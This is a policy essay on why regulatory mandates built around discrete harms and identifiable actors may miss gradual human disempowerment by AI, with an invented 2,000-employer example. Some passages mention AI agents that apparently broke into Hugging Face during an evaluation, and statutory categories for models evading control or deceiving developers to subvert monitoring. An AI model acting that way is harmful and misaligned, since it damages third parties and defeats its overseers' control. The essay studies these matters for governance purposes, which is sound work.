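# Regulatory mandates built around identifiable harms and regulated actors, and what they miss

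## How a regulator's mandate works, and the kind of loss it may miss

A regulatory mandate is the task and powers that a statute gives a public authority, including whom it may act against and when. Food agencies, banking supervisors, competition authorities and product-safety commissions all have mandates. A regulator can inspect, issue orders, fine or sue only where a statute allows it. Most statutes require the regulator to identify a harm or danger, someone legally answerable for it, and a link between the two.

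That design suits a contaminated batch of food or a heater that catches fire. It is less suited to a loss that builds up over years from many lawful decisions, none serious on its own. Gradual disempowerment, much debated since 2025, may be such a loss. It is the erosion of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work through which people exercised that influence. If it happened, regulators' ability to respond would depend largely on how legislatures had written their mandates.

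### The parts of a mandate

The US Consumer Product Safety Act is a useful example because its parts are easy to tell apart. The interest it protects is the public's safety from injury by consumer products. The regulator is the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and the regulated parties are the manufacturers, distributors and retailers of those products. When the Commission issues an order, one of these firms is the addressee, the party that must obey it.

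A mandate also sets a trigger, the fact a regulator must establish before it may use a power. For a recall, the trigger is a "substantial product hazard". Under the U.S. Code, this means either that a product breaks an applicable safety rule and so creates a substantial risk of injury to the public, or that it has a defect that creates such a risk, given the pattern of the defect, the number of defective products on the market, the severity of the risk or other considerations. The second definition doesn't require a breach of any rule, and neither requires that anyone has been hurt. A mandate can therefore allow a regulator to act before harm occurs, but the Commission must still find a particular product that breaks a rule or has a defect.

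Once the Commission has made that finding and decided that the public needs a warning, the U.S. Code lets it order the manufacturer, or any distributor or retailer, to stop distributing the product and to notify others who handle it. The same chapter of the U.S. Code (2015) provides for civil penalties, criminal penalties and injunctions. Other provisions limit the Commission's power. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* explains, the Commission can generally order a recall only after an administrative hearing, and a firm harmed by the order can challenge it. In writing safety rules, the Commission must usually defer to voluntary standards, which private industry largely drafts. The chapter also lets courts review the Commission's rules.

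Two further headings in that chapter, "Suits for damages" and "Private remedies", belong to a different branch of law. Under private liability, an injured person sues the party that injured them, usually after the event and for compensation. A regulator acts on the public's behalf, can often act before anyone is injured, and does not need a victim with the money and patience to sue. Still, the two branches share some assumptions, and AI makes those assumptions harder to rely on in both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it uncertain whether existing liability law can cope with AI, because victims find it hard to trace a harm to a specific design choice and because developers, application builders, deployers and users all share responsibility. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) goes further, arguing that liability law presumes traceable causal chains and identifiable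 human agents, and that both are increasingly absent with AI systems.

Regulators typically have to establish three things: a harmful event or a real danger of one, a responsible party they can address, and a causal chain from that party's conduct to the event. With a faulty heater, these are the fire, the maker and the defect. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) finds a similar assumption in recent AI regulation, that officials can identify harms, list them and mitigate them one at a time, as if each risk were an attribute of a particular system. This criticism concerns how the rules are conceived and does not measure how they perform. Some statutes also relax one or more of the three requirements. Still, the criticism indicates what kind of problem regulators would miss.

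### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, gives the best-known account of such a problem. It starts with why economies, cultures and states have served human interests as well as they have. Part of the reason is explicit control, through voting and choosing what to buy. The other part is implicit control, which comes from these systems needing people to function. That need has kept them roughly in line with what people want. A government funded by income tax has a stake in keeping its citizens healthy and employed, and commanders of a conscript army have to consider what the conscripts will refuse to do. Nobody has to design this protection or vote for it, and it lasts only as long as these systems depend on people.

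In the second step, AI replaces human labour and thinking across all these domains, so institutions depend less on people. Elections may continue and shops may stay open, but a state that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes loses one of its reasons to listen to them. Explicit controls such as voting then have to keep institutions responsive without the help of that dependence, which they have never done before.

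Competition then pushes firms and agencies to take people out of their decisions, because a rival that doesn't pay for people's time can act faster and more cheaply. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a catalogue of ways in which civilisation could fail, makes the same point about institutions, arguing that each transfer of a decision to a machine may be reasonable but that together the transfers weaken the bodies through which people contest decisions and revise objectives. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, suggests that people will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If those teams win because they are more efficient, and their output drifts away from the values of people working alone, economically important work will drift away from those values too.

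The fourth step is that the domains reinforce one another. Economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change alters how people vote and spend. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the process could become effectively irreversible and end in the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Their argument depends on AI doing roughly what its buyers want and on those buyers competing, not on a hostile AI system, a sudden jump in capability or a conspiracy.

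The last step, irreversibility, is the hardest to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as requiring both that people have lost meaningful influence and that they have no realistic means of getting it back. Low influence at one moment establishes only the first condition. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a connection between the two. Institutions come to treat human deliberation as an expensive delay and delegate more to machines. People then get out of practice at the delegated tasks and can no longer challenge the machines' decisions. This chain is plausible, but the paper states it with too much certainty, since each link could hold in one institution and fail in another.

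### Objections, and how far they reach

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind contain too little sociology. He accuses both Kulveit and colleagues and a related scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh of technological determinism, the view that technology drives social change. He argues that every feedback loop in these scenarios makes matters worse. Yet people notice what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and unions in the creative industries have already gone on strike and bargained over AI. On his reading, Kulveit and colleagues address revolt only marginally, by assuming that an AI-equipped security apparatus would contain it. He also doubts that the change would come everywhere at once, because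 the United States, the European Union and China govern technology so differently. He expects events to take several paths, with some backlash and some open conflict, rather than the single path of decline in the scenarios.

Much of this seems right. A smooth, worldwide decline is the least believable part of the gradual scenario, and a forecast without any countervailing force is incomplete. But the historical cases support the argument less than they first appear to. Jedlička notes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, and the machines stayed. Those workers could also see the loom that had taken their livelihood. When a loss is spread thinly over every workplace and office, fewer people have a reason to protest, and there is no obvious place to do it.

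He also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them, that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades, and that the self-correction of past societies is not guaranteed to work against AI that outthinks them. The measures he lists that might calm the conflict include redistribution, protected roles for people and other institutional measures, nearly all of which work through law. If regulators have no power to act on a gradual loss, the pushback he expects loses one of its main channels, so his critique makes the scope of their mandates more important.

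The economist Tyler Cowen raises different objections in *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a Marginal Revolution blog post on the original paper. He asks when humans were ever in control. He also sees no reason to expect that AI systems would collude against people across firms and borders, and thinks that decentralised AI with many human owners and "checks and balances forever" is more likely. The collusion objection doesn't address the paper's argument, which depends on parallel choices by competitors who need never communicate. The question about control is harder to dismiss. If ordinary people have had little say over the economy or the culture, they have less to lose, and anyone who claims a loss must specify a baseline.

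A related hope is that one part of society will correct another. *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches* observes that people who study one domain tend to count on another to fix its problems, expecting the state to regulate the economy, or culture to discipline the state. Each hope is reasonable on its own, but a falling reliance on people weakens the economy, the state and culture at the same time. The observation shows that such correction is not guaranteed, but not that it will fail. Much depends on whether the humans who own AI systems keep steering them, which neither side has settled.

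All of this is argument and analogy, and it doesn't give a reliable probability of gradual disempowerment. But the scenario doesn't have to be likely to test a mandate, as long as it is coherent and doesn't require anyone to break the law.

### Individual, collective and societal harm

In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and classifies it by whose interest is set back. Her example is a biased facial recognition system. When the system leads to discrimination against a particular person of colour, that person suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of this injury across all the people of colour whom the system scans. But everyone, including people whom the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Damage to that interest is societal harm, which is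 more than the sum of the injuries to individuals.

Smuha gives practical reasons why the law tends to miss societal harm. People often do not know that an opaque system has affected them, or cannot prove it. Even when they know, each person's injury may be too small to justify a complaint. The damage to society usually appears later than the practice that caused it and builds up through repetition, with many actors contributing and none feeling responsible. Her remedies borrow from environmental law, which faced similar problems with pollution. Kommerskollegium's *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade, builds on her work and reports a similar gap in EU rules.

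Harms range from discrete to diffuse. A discrete harm is an injury with a time, a place and identifiable victims, such as a burn from a faulty heater. A diffuse harm is a loss spread so thinly over people and time that no single instance is serious. Gradual disempowerment would be diffuse and in most respects societal, but it does not clearly fit Smuha's definition, which counts only wrongful setbacks as harm. Biased facial recognition wrongs someone, but a firm that buys better software and lets it schedule deliveries does not, and it is not clear that two thousand such firms do either.

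### An invented case: 2,000 employers

The difficulty is easier to examine with numbers. The following case is invented, and the figures in it are chosen for easy arithmetic.

A hypothetical economy has 2,000 employers of equal size, whose staff at first make all the decisions. The employers all buy AI from the same three vendors, and each year each one hands over to AI a tenth of the decisions its staff still make. After *n* years people make 0.9ⁿ of all decisions, so their share drops below half in the seventh year and is about 35% after ten. Every step is lawful and profitable. No AI system malfunctions or deceives anyone, and each employer does the same as its competitors. In the first year, when the steps are largest, each employer hands over one in 20,000 of the economy's decisions.

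A share of decisions is only a rough measure of influence, because approving a day's leave and closing a factory each count as one decision. A manager who signs whatever the software recommends still counts as a human decision-maker, so the figure of 35% could overstate people's influence in the example. It could also understate their influence, because an employer that delegates nine decisions in ten but can take them back next week has given up very little influence.

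Influence is lost when taking decisions back from machines becomes too difficult, and the percentages do not show when that happens. In the first years an employer can reverse course with some overtime and a few new hires. Later, the people who knew how to do the work have retired or moved on, nobody has trained successors, and suppliers and customers have rebuilt their systems around instant machine replies. Jedlička, writing about technological lock-in generally, attributes the difficulty of reversal more to coordination, sunk costs and organisational routine than to technical superiority. Here all three accumulate without anyone deciding that they should. An employer that wants its decisions back in the eighth year has to pay to rehire and retrain staff, while 1,999 competitors do not.

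## The harmful event: what a regulator must show

In the employers example, people lose most of their decisions within ten years, and nobody can name the day it happened. Whether a regulator could act on such a loss depends first on how its statute describes harm, which legislatures have considerable freedom to decide. Lin (2006), in *The Unifying Role of Harm in Environmental Law*, argues that harm is a "normative concept", reflecting a community's judgment about which setbacks are serious, and that no objective definition fits every case. Nuisance law, from which environmental law grew, has at times protected a landowner's light, view and even peace of mind, but tort law more generally, the law of compensation for wrongs, traditionally recognised only direct and tangible injuries to people or property.

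Lin also writes that American law usually lets firms make and use a chemical until someone shows that it is harmful, and only then do regulators restrict or ban it. Regulators control medicines and pesticides more closely because they are meant to have some toxic effect on organisms. A legislature can therefore choose both which setbacks count and how much a regulator must prove before acting. Legislatures have made very different choices in consumer protection, workplace safety and AI laws.

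### Unfair practices: "substantial injury"

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Congress kept the wording general because legislators thought any list of unfair practices would soon become outdated and leave loopholes, according to the FTC's (1980) policy statement on unfairness.

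Congress later narrowed the definition of an unfair practice by adding Section 5(n) to the FTC Act in 1994. Under that section, a practice can be called unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers" and the injury is both "not reasonably avoidable by consumers themselves" and "not outweighed by countervailing benefits to consumers or to competition".

The FTC has long read "substantial" injury to include diffuse harm. According to a footnote in the 1980 statement, "a small harm to a large number of people" can be substantial, and so can a serious danger of concrete injury. Suppose a firm adds an unauthorised $2 to ten million phone bills. No customer would sue over $2, but the firm has taken $20 million, and the FTC can act on the total. This is the best reply to the claim that the law ignores diffuse harm, and it is convincing where the harm is a loss of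 money.

Adding up harms works less well for some losses, because the FTC counts only the kinds of harm it recognises. Its policy statement on unfairness excludes trivial and merely speculative harms. Most substantial injuries involve money, though unwarranted risks to health and safety can also count. Emotional impact and other "more subjective types of harm" ordinarily do not count.

In the first year of the employers example, each employer's step is tiny, but together the employers hand over a tenth of the economy's decisions. The case fails to show "injury", because losing a say in decisions is neither a loss of money nor a danger to health. The words "to consumers" are another obstacle, because people in the example lose influence mainly as managers, workers and citizens. As consumers, they probably gain from lower prices, and the FTC must weigh those gains against any harm. It also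 counts the costs of a remedy, including reduced incentives to innovate.

The "not reasonably avoidable" requirement becomes easier to satisfy over time. At first, a customer who wants a person to decide on a complaint or a loan can probably find a company that offers this. After ten years, every competitor has handed about 65% of its decisions to AI, so shopping around may no longer help.

The FTC could regulate many employers at once, because it can write rules for a whole industry, as it did to preserve the claims of people who buy defective goods on credit. But section 5(n) applies to those rules too, so the FTC would still need to show the kind of injury that section requires.

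In a variation on the example, an AI vendor might withhold a small firm's own records so that the firm could not resume making the decisions itself. The 1980 statement describes a similar practice, in which a seller's staff took home furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy services or parts. The FTC would have a plausible case against the vendor if it treated the firm as a consumer and could show a financial loss. That case would be about lock-in and would not affect employers who delegate willingly.

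Before 1994, the FTC could also try to establish unfairness without separate proof of injury. In its 1980 statement, it took the view that a clear and well-established public policy could sometimes be enough. It had used this reasoning against a mail-order firm that sued its customers in courts they could not reasonably reach, drawing an analogy to the constitutional guarantee of due process. A statute declaring that people should keep control of certain decisions might have given the FTC a similar basis for action.

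By the FTC's own later account, it began in the 1970s to use its unfairness power against perceived violations of public policy, and this "misuse" caused consternation in Congress. After a political fight, Congress limited this use through section 5(n), which allows public policy as evidence of unfairness but not as "a primary basis" for a finding. According to the same account, the FTC overcorrected and almost entirely avoided using its unfairness power during the 1990s.

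In *Unfairness, Reconstructed*, the legal scholar Herrine proposes reinterpreting the test's elements of injury, avoidability and the balancing of benefits in terms of domination. A regulator concerned with one party's power over another would come closer to addressing the employers example than one concerned with money. But domination usually implies a dominant party, and the example doesn't require one. The limit on public policy, which the article also discusses, could be another obstacle.

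### Workplace hazards: "significant risk"

Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the US Secretary of Labor sets workplace safety standards through the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and can do so before any accident or injury occurs. In the 1980 Benzene case, the US Supreme Court decided what OSHA must show before it issues a standard.

Benzene is a toxic liquid found in motor fuels, solvents and pesticides. By the 1970s researchers had linked it to leukaemia, mostly by studying heavily exposed workers. One study of Turkish shoemakers, whose workshop air contained 150 to 650 parts per million, found 13 cases per 100,000 workers, compared with a normal rate of 6. The US limit was already 10 parts per million. OSHA's policy was to presume that no level of a carcinogen was safe and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. So in 1978 it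 cut the limit to 1 part per million. It had asked for comments on whether industry could comply, but not on whether 10 parts per million was dangerous.

Five justices voted against the new limit, though they did not agree on the reasons. Justice Stevens, writing for the plurality, reasoned that the Act requires workplaces to be safe but not risk-free. Before issuing a standard, OSHA must therefore find that a significant risk exists and that a change in practices would remove or reduce it.

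The plurality said that if a drink of chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion risk of fatal cancer, the risk clearly could not be significant. If regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, a reasonable person might well consider it significant. These risks differ by a factor of a million, and the plurality left OSHA to decide, in the first instance, where between them a risk becomes significant. Only three of the nine justices supported this part of the opinion.

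In the same part, the three justices said that OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, but that this test was "not a mathematical straitjacket". OSHA did not have to wait for deaths or reach scientific certainty. It could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientific opinion supported them.

The illustrations also show how much depends on the unit of measurement, since one concerns a single drink and the other a habit. If 200 million people each had one of those drinks every day, about 73 people would die each year from 73 billion drinks. Diffuse harm is easiest to miss when officials have to assess each act alone, because a regulator that judged each drink separately would see nothing significant, even though dozens of people in the whole population would die every year.

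In some ways OSHA's mandate fits the employers example better than the FTC's does. OSHA regulates employers, can bind all 2,000 with one standard and can act before a harmful event. But the example does not meet the "safe or healthful employment" requirement, because software does not endanger anyone's body merely by making decisions. OSHA's standards for toxic materials and harmful physical agents must protect workers from "material impairment of health or functional capacity". A lawyer might argue that workers who lose skills through disuse lose functional capacity, but the argument would probably fail because scheduling software is neither toxic nor a physical agent.

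Even if a legislature passed a similar statute to protect human influence, the regulator would have difficulty showing that a risk was "significant". In the Benzene case, scientists had evidence from very high exposures, and the dispute was about what it implied for low ones. The equivalent of very high exposure here is an economy that has handed over nearly all its decisions to AI, and nobody has yet observed one. The regulator would have to rely on theory and analogy, which may leave more uncertainty than the plurality's opinion allows.

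Another part of the plurality's reasoning may be more useful for dealing with a slow loss. Once OSHA has set a limit, it can require monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to less than that limit, to check whether the limit is too high. With an equivalent power, a regulator in the employers example could, for instance, regularly check whether each employer still has staff who can do the delegated work. The regulator would still need a statute that granted this power without first requiring proof of significant risk.

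### Frontier AI: a "single incident"

Three US states have written legal triggers specifically for advanced AI, and all three describe large, sudden harm. California passed the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text.

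The central term is "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour by the model:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
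- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The law applies even if no catastrophe has happened. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and the state can penalise them if they don't. The definition of catastrophic risk therefore determines what developers have to look for. A developer that studied weapons and cyberattacks thoroughly could comply without ever considering how many decisions its customers hand over to its models.

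The employers example does not meet the "single incident" requirement, because it consists of 20,000 separate annual steps (2,000 employers over ten years), and no single step causes the loss. Even without those two words, the definition would not cover the example, because the steps kill or injure nobody and destroy no property. SB 53 counts intangible property, but nobody owns a share of society's decisions. Of the listed behaviours, "evading the control" of a user comes closest, but the models do not evade anyone's control, because the employers give it up themselves.

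An earlier draft was wider in one respect. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reports that the July 2025 version covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". If one model stole $1.1 billion over a year by taking $1,000 from each of 1.1 million bank accounts, the thefts would fit the draft's "scheme, or course of conduct" well. Under the enacted wording, the developer could argue that each theft was a separate incident and that none came near $1 billion.

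The deleted words would therefore have helped with gradual harm by one model but done little about the employers, whose separate, lawful purchases are not a scheme. The draft also still required casualties or damage. Its casualty threshold was more than 100 people, while the final law's is more than 50, so the final law is broader in this respect.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes that legislators made to address opposition to the bill. The changes include "narrowing and refining various definitions", though the list does not specifically mention the words about schemes. Legislators also limited some categories of reportable incident to incidents that actually result in harm.

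New York and Illinois have followed California's final wording. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the New York legislature replaced "critical harm" in the RAISE Act with "catastrophic risk" and specified harm from a single incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds and behaviours as SB 53.

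The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) used the same definition in its engrossed text, which predates final passage. Capitol News Illinois (2026) covered the signing event on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the enacted definition as virtually identical to those of California and New York. The Illinois and New York laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

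All three laws also require developers to report a "critical safety incident". California allows 15 days and the New York and Illinois texts allow 72 hours, but the deadline is 24 hours in all three states if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One type of reportable incident requires no injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This lets officials learn of some near misses, but it does not help with the employers example, where the models deceive nobody.

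### The EU AI Act: "serious incident" and "significant harm"

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has a much lower threshold. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four results: death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A single death qualifies, as does a breach of fundamental rights that causes no physical damage. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers of those systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities.

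The employers example does not meet the "incident or malfunctioning" condition, because every system works as its buyer intended. But the Act treats many AI systems for recruitment and promotion as high-risk, so if one of the three vendors sold a system that rejected women because of their sex, the vendor would have to report the resulting breach of EU equality law. The authority would then learn about discrimination at particular employers, but not that people were making a smaller share of decisions, because no EU obligation requires employers to leave any particular share to people.

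Article 5(1)(a) instead bans certain AI practices outright. It covers systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The technique must have the aim or effect of "materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group, and must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". Both a vendor that sells such a system and an employer that uses it can breach the ban.

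In some respects this wording suits diffuse harm, because an authority does not have to wait for the harm to occur and can consider harm to a group. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal was narrower, covering only physical or psychological harm to a person. One of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, also mentions harms that accumulate over time, but in a passage about exploiting vulnerable people.

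The example nonetheless doesn't meet the "manipulative or deceptive" requirement. The employers delegate because AI is faster and cheaper, and nobody has tricked them. The ban might apply if a vendor designed its software to hide alternatives or overstate its reliability, so that managers stopped checking its recommendations. An authority would still have to show significant harm to those managers or to other people. The reference to a group of persons covers Smuha's collective harm. Societal harm is harder to fit under that wording, and most of the loss in the employers example is societal.

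### A discrete harm: the break-in at Hugging Face

A harm is much easier to respond to when it has a date and a victim, as a break-in from July 2026 shows. Between 11 and 13 July, attackers broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own AI agents had probably been responsible. The victim, the dates and the agents' likely developer were therefore all known nine days after the attack began.

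On 26 August, OpenAI and two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood, published reports on what had happened. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. The obvious way to start an inquiry like this is to request one company's records for particular days and ask another company what it lost.

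The FTC was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers before OpenAI disclosed the incident, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026). Its investigation is therefore not part of that response, although an official confirmed it only on 30 September. A Senate inquiry doesn't depend on any of the statutory triggers described here. So the episode is good evidence that a discrete harm helps investigators, but weaker evidence that regulators' own triggers work.

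In California, a report of a critical safety incident must include its date, a short and plain description, and the reasons it qualifies. A report of the break-in could easily give the date and description. In the employers example, someone could report that people's share of decisions fell below half in the seventh year, but there would be no incident to describe.

Even the break-in, which had a known date, victim and developer, could fall outside the definition in California's SB 53. If nobody suffered bodily injury and the damage stayed below $1 billion, the only remaining category is a model's deception of its developer. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation at the time. OpenAI would have had to report the incident under that category only if the agents used deception to subvert its controls or monitoring, the evaluation was not designed to elicit such deception, and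 the episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

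## The responsible party: who can be ordered to do what

In the employers example, a regulator could easily list the 2,000 employers and the three vendors. It would still need a statute that covers them and an action to order them to take.

### How legislatures choose addressees

Some statutes apply only to certain sectors. The FTC Act covers "persons, partnerships, or corporations" but excludes banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions, airlines and common carriers (businesses, such as telephone companies, that must serve everyone). It also excludes meatpackers and livestock dealers to the extent that a 1921 statute covers them. The Act defines a corporation as a body that carries on business for its own profit or that of its members, which leaves out most charities, universities and non-profit hospitals, but not trade associations that make money for their members.

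Most of these exclusions divide work between regulators rather than leave a gap in the law. Banking supervisors police unfair practices at banks, and the Department of Transportation does so at airlines. But the division makes it harder to act on a total across sectors. Suppose that 300 of the 2,000 employers are banks, airlines and non-profit hospitals. The FTC could address at most the other 1,700, and several other authorities would share the 300. Each authority might correctly find that its own sector was delegating no faster than the rest of the economy.

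Under product-safety law, the product determines who can be ordered to act. The Consumer Product Safety Commission could not recall the software that a haulage company buys to plan its routes, because it is not a consumer product. A wider definition of "product" would not be enough, because the loss in the example comes from thousands of different uses of AI, not from any one product.

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. In the employers example, the vendors are providers and the employers are deployers. Banks, charities and public authorities can all be deployers, so these roles cover more of the economy than the FTC Act does. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk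 system, or substantially modifies one, takes on the provider's duties.

Most of those duties apply only to high-risk systems. The Act's list of these includes systems for recruiting, promoting or dismissing workers, allocating tasks according to workers' behaviour or traits, and assessing people's creditworthiness. Software that orders stock, sets prices or plans deliveries is usually not on the list. Employers could therefore hand a large part of their decisions to such software, and neither they nor the vendors would take on any high-risk duties.

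### When everyone does their part properly

Many officials contribute in many ways to a government's decisions, which makes it hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. He argued that individual officials can still be responsible, and that each should be judged by whether their conduct helped cause the outcome and whether they could have acted otherwise.

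Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have," which every employer in the example could offer. If it worked for one employer, it would work for all of them, and nobody would be responsible. He also recommends describing outcomes narrowly. It may be impossible to name anyone who caused all the environmental harm from the Gulf oil spill, but investigators can find out who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well.

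A narrow description also helps somewhat to identify which employers are responsible. Nobody in particular caused people's share of decisions to fall to 35%, but if a hospital no longer employs anyone who can draw up a staff rota, its managers are responsible. But Thompson's cases are disasters in which people made mistakes or neglected their duties, while the hospital's managers bought software that works, and no law required them to keep the skill.

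Thompson accepts that blaming individuals has limits even when they made mistakes, because the damage can exceed the sum of their faults. His remedy is to appoint overseers in advance, with the independence and knowledge to monitor an organisation's structure and recommend changes. If they neglect that task, the public will know whom to blame. A company or government department can appoint its own overseers, but a legislature would probably have to appoint them for 2,000 competing employers, and it would also have to decide what they could order.

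Smuha finds the problem of many hands at three levels in AI. Components from different makers interact within one system, different people within an organisation shape how it uses the system, and many organisations use such systems at once. At the third level, where the loss in the employers example arises, she considers it virtually impossible to identify the problematic cause, and there may be no single cause. The AI Act's roles help mostly with the first two levels, by dividing duties between the firm that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it.

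The sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that institutions produce a lack of responsibility. In *Organised Irresponsibility in the Post-Truth Era*, Galantino (2022) explains Beck's term "organised irresponsibility" as a system in which people and organisations jointly create risks and avoid answering for them. Beck connected this with the law, because courts can rarely hold those who contribute to damage responsible if nobody can trace it to a single person or organisation. One of his examples was the global market, where no participant is strong enough to change the overall flow, and the employers are in much the same position.

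The idea is useful, but it can understate what the law can do. Galantino discusses a 2007 accident at the ThyssenKrupp plant in Turin, one of the most serious workplace accidents in Italian history. The trial found serious individual fault despite the complexity of the plant's safety systems. She objects that concentrating on the people at fault left the organisational causes unexamined. A court can therefore find a responsible party in a complicated case if somebody neglected a duty, but nobody in the employers example has done so.

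Beck (2006), in *Living in the world risk society*, adds that institutions tend to pass responsibility to individuals, such as by leaving the unknown long-term risks of genetically modified food to the "responsible consumer". The equivalent here would be to tell customers to choose companies in which people still make the decisions, but that choice becomes harder as every company delegates. Beck also had some hope that the shock of global dangers would expose organised irresponsibility and impose costs even on those with the law on their side, but a gradual loss may never produce such a shock.

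### Duties that protect one decision at a time

EU law already contains duties to keep people involved in decisions. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, where a law authorises it, or where the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

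In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied Article 22 to a loan refusal in which two companies had played a part. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score for her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it withheld the details, which it considered a trade secret, and said that its customers made the lending decisions. The bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

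The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise the firm that understood the score would owe people nothing under Article 22, leaving a gap in their protection. The ruling shows that a court can move responsibility from the user of an automated judgement to its supplier. It may not extend to all three vendors, because SCHUFA calculated scores as its own business, and the GDPR treats a vendor that only runs software on an employer's instructions differently.

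In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, describes the existing rule as a general ban with listed exceptions and objects to the Commission's plan to move away from the ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, reads the proposal similarly. The Commission's text would also let a firm rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

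EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop the change to Article 22. The governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes its main amendments but does not mention Article 22. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, so the existing article remained in force.

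The AI Act addresses the same concern through system design. Under Article 14, providers must build each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

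Both laws can improve individual decisions, but neither limits how many decisions an organisation automates. Suppose one employer in the example makes 10,000 decisions a year, of which 1,000 affect particular people seriously enough for Article 22 to apply. The other 9,000 concern things like stock and delivery routes, and the employer can automate all of them. It can also automate any of the 1,000 that fall under an exception. If all 1,000 do, and 2% of the people affected ask for human intervention, the employer will have complied fully even though staff look at only 20 of the 10,000 decisions.

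Keeping a person involved in every case does not set a limit either. A manager who reviews 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. Regulators' guidance on Article 22 says that token human review does not count, which rules out a manager who approves everything without looking, but a competent manager who reads each recommendation and almost always agrees would probably satisfy the rule. Smuha notes that where public bodies have large backlogs, an official's thorough review can come to look like just a delay.

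The exception for consent adds another difficulty because, as Smuha points out, people can give up an individual protection for personal gain, leaving others exposed to the indirect effects. A loan applicant may benefit from accepting an automated decision to get a faster answer. But if every applicant does the same, the bank no longer needs lending officers, and later applicants who want a human decision may be unable to get one.

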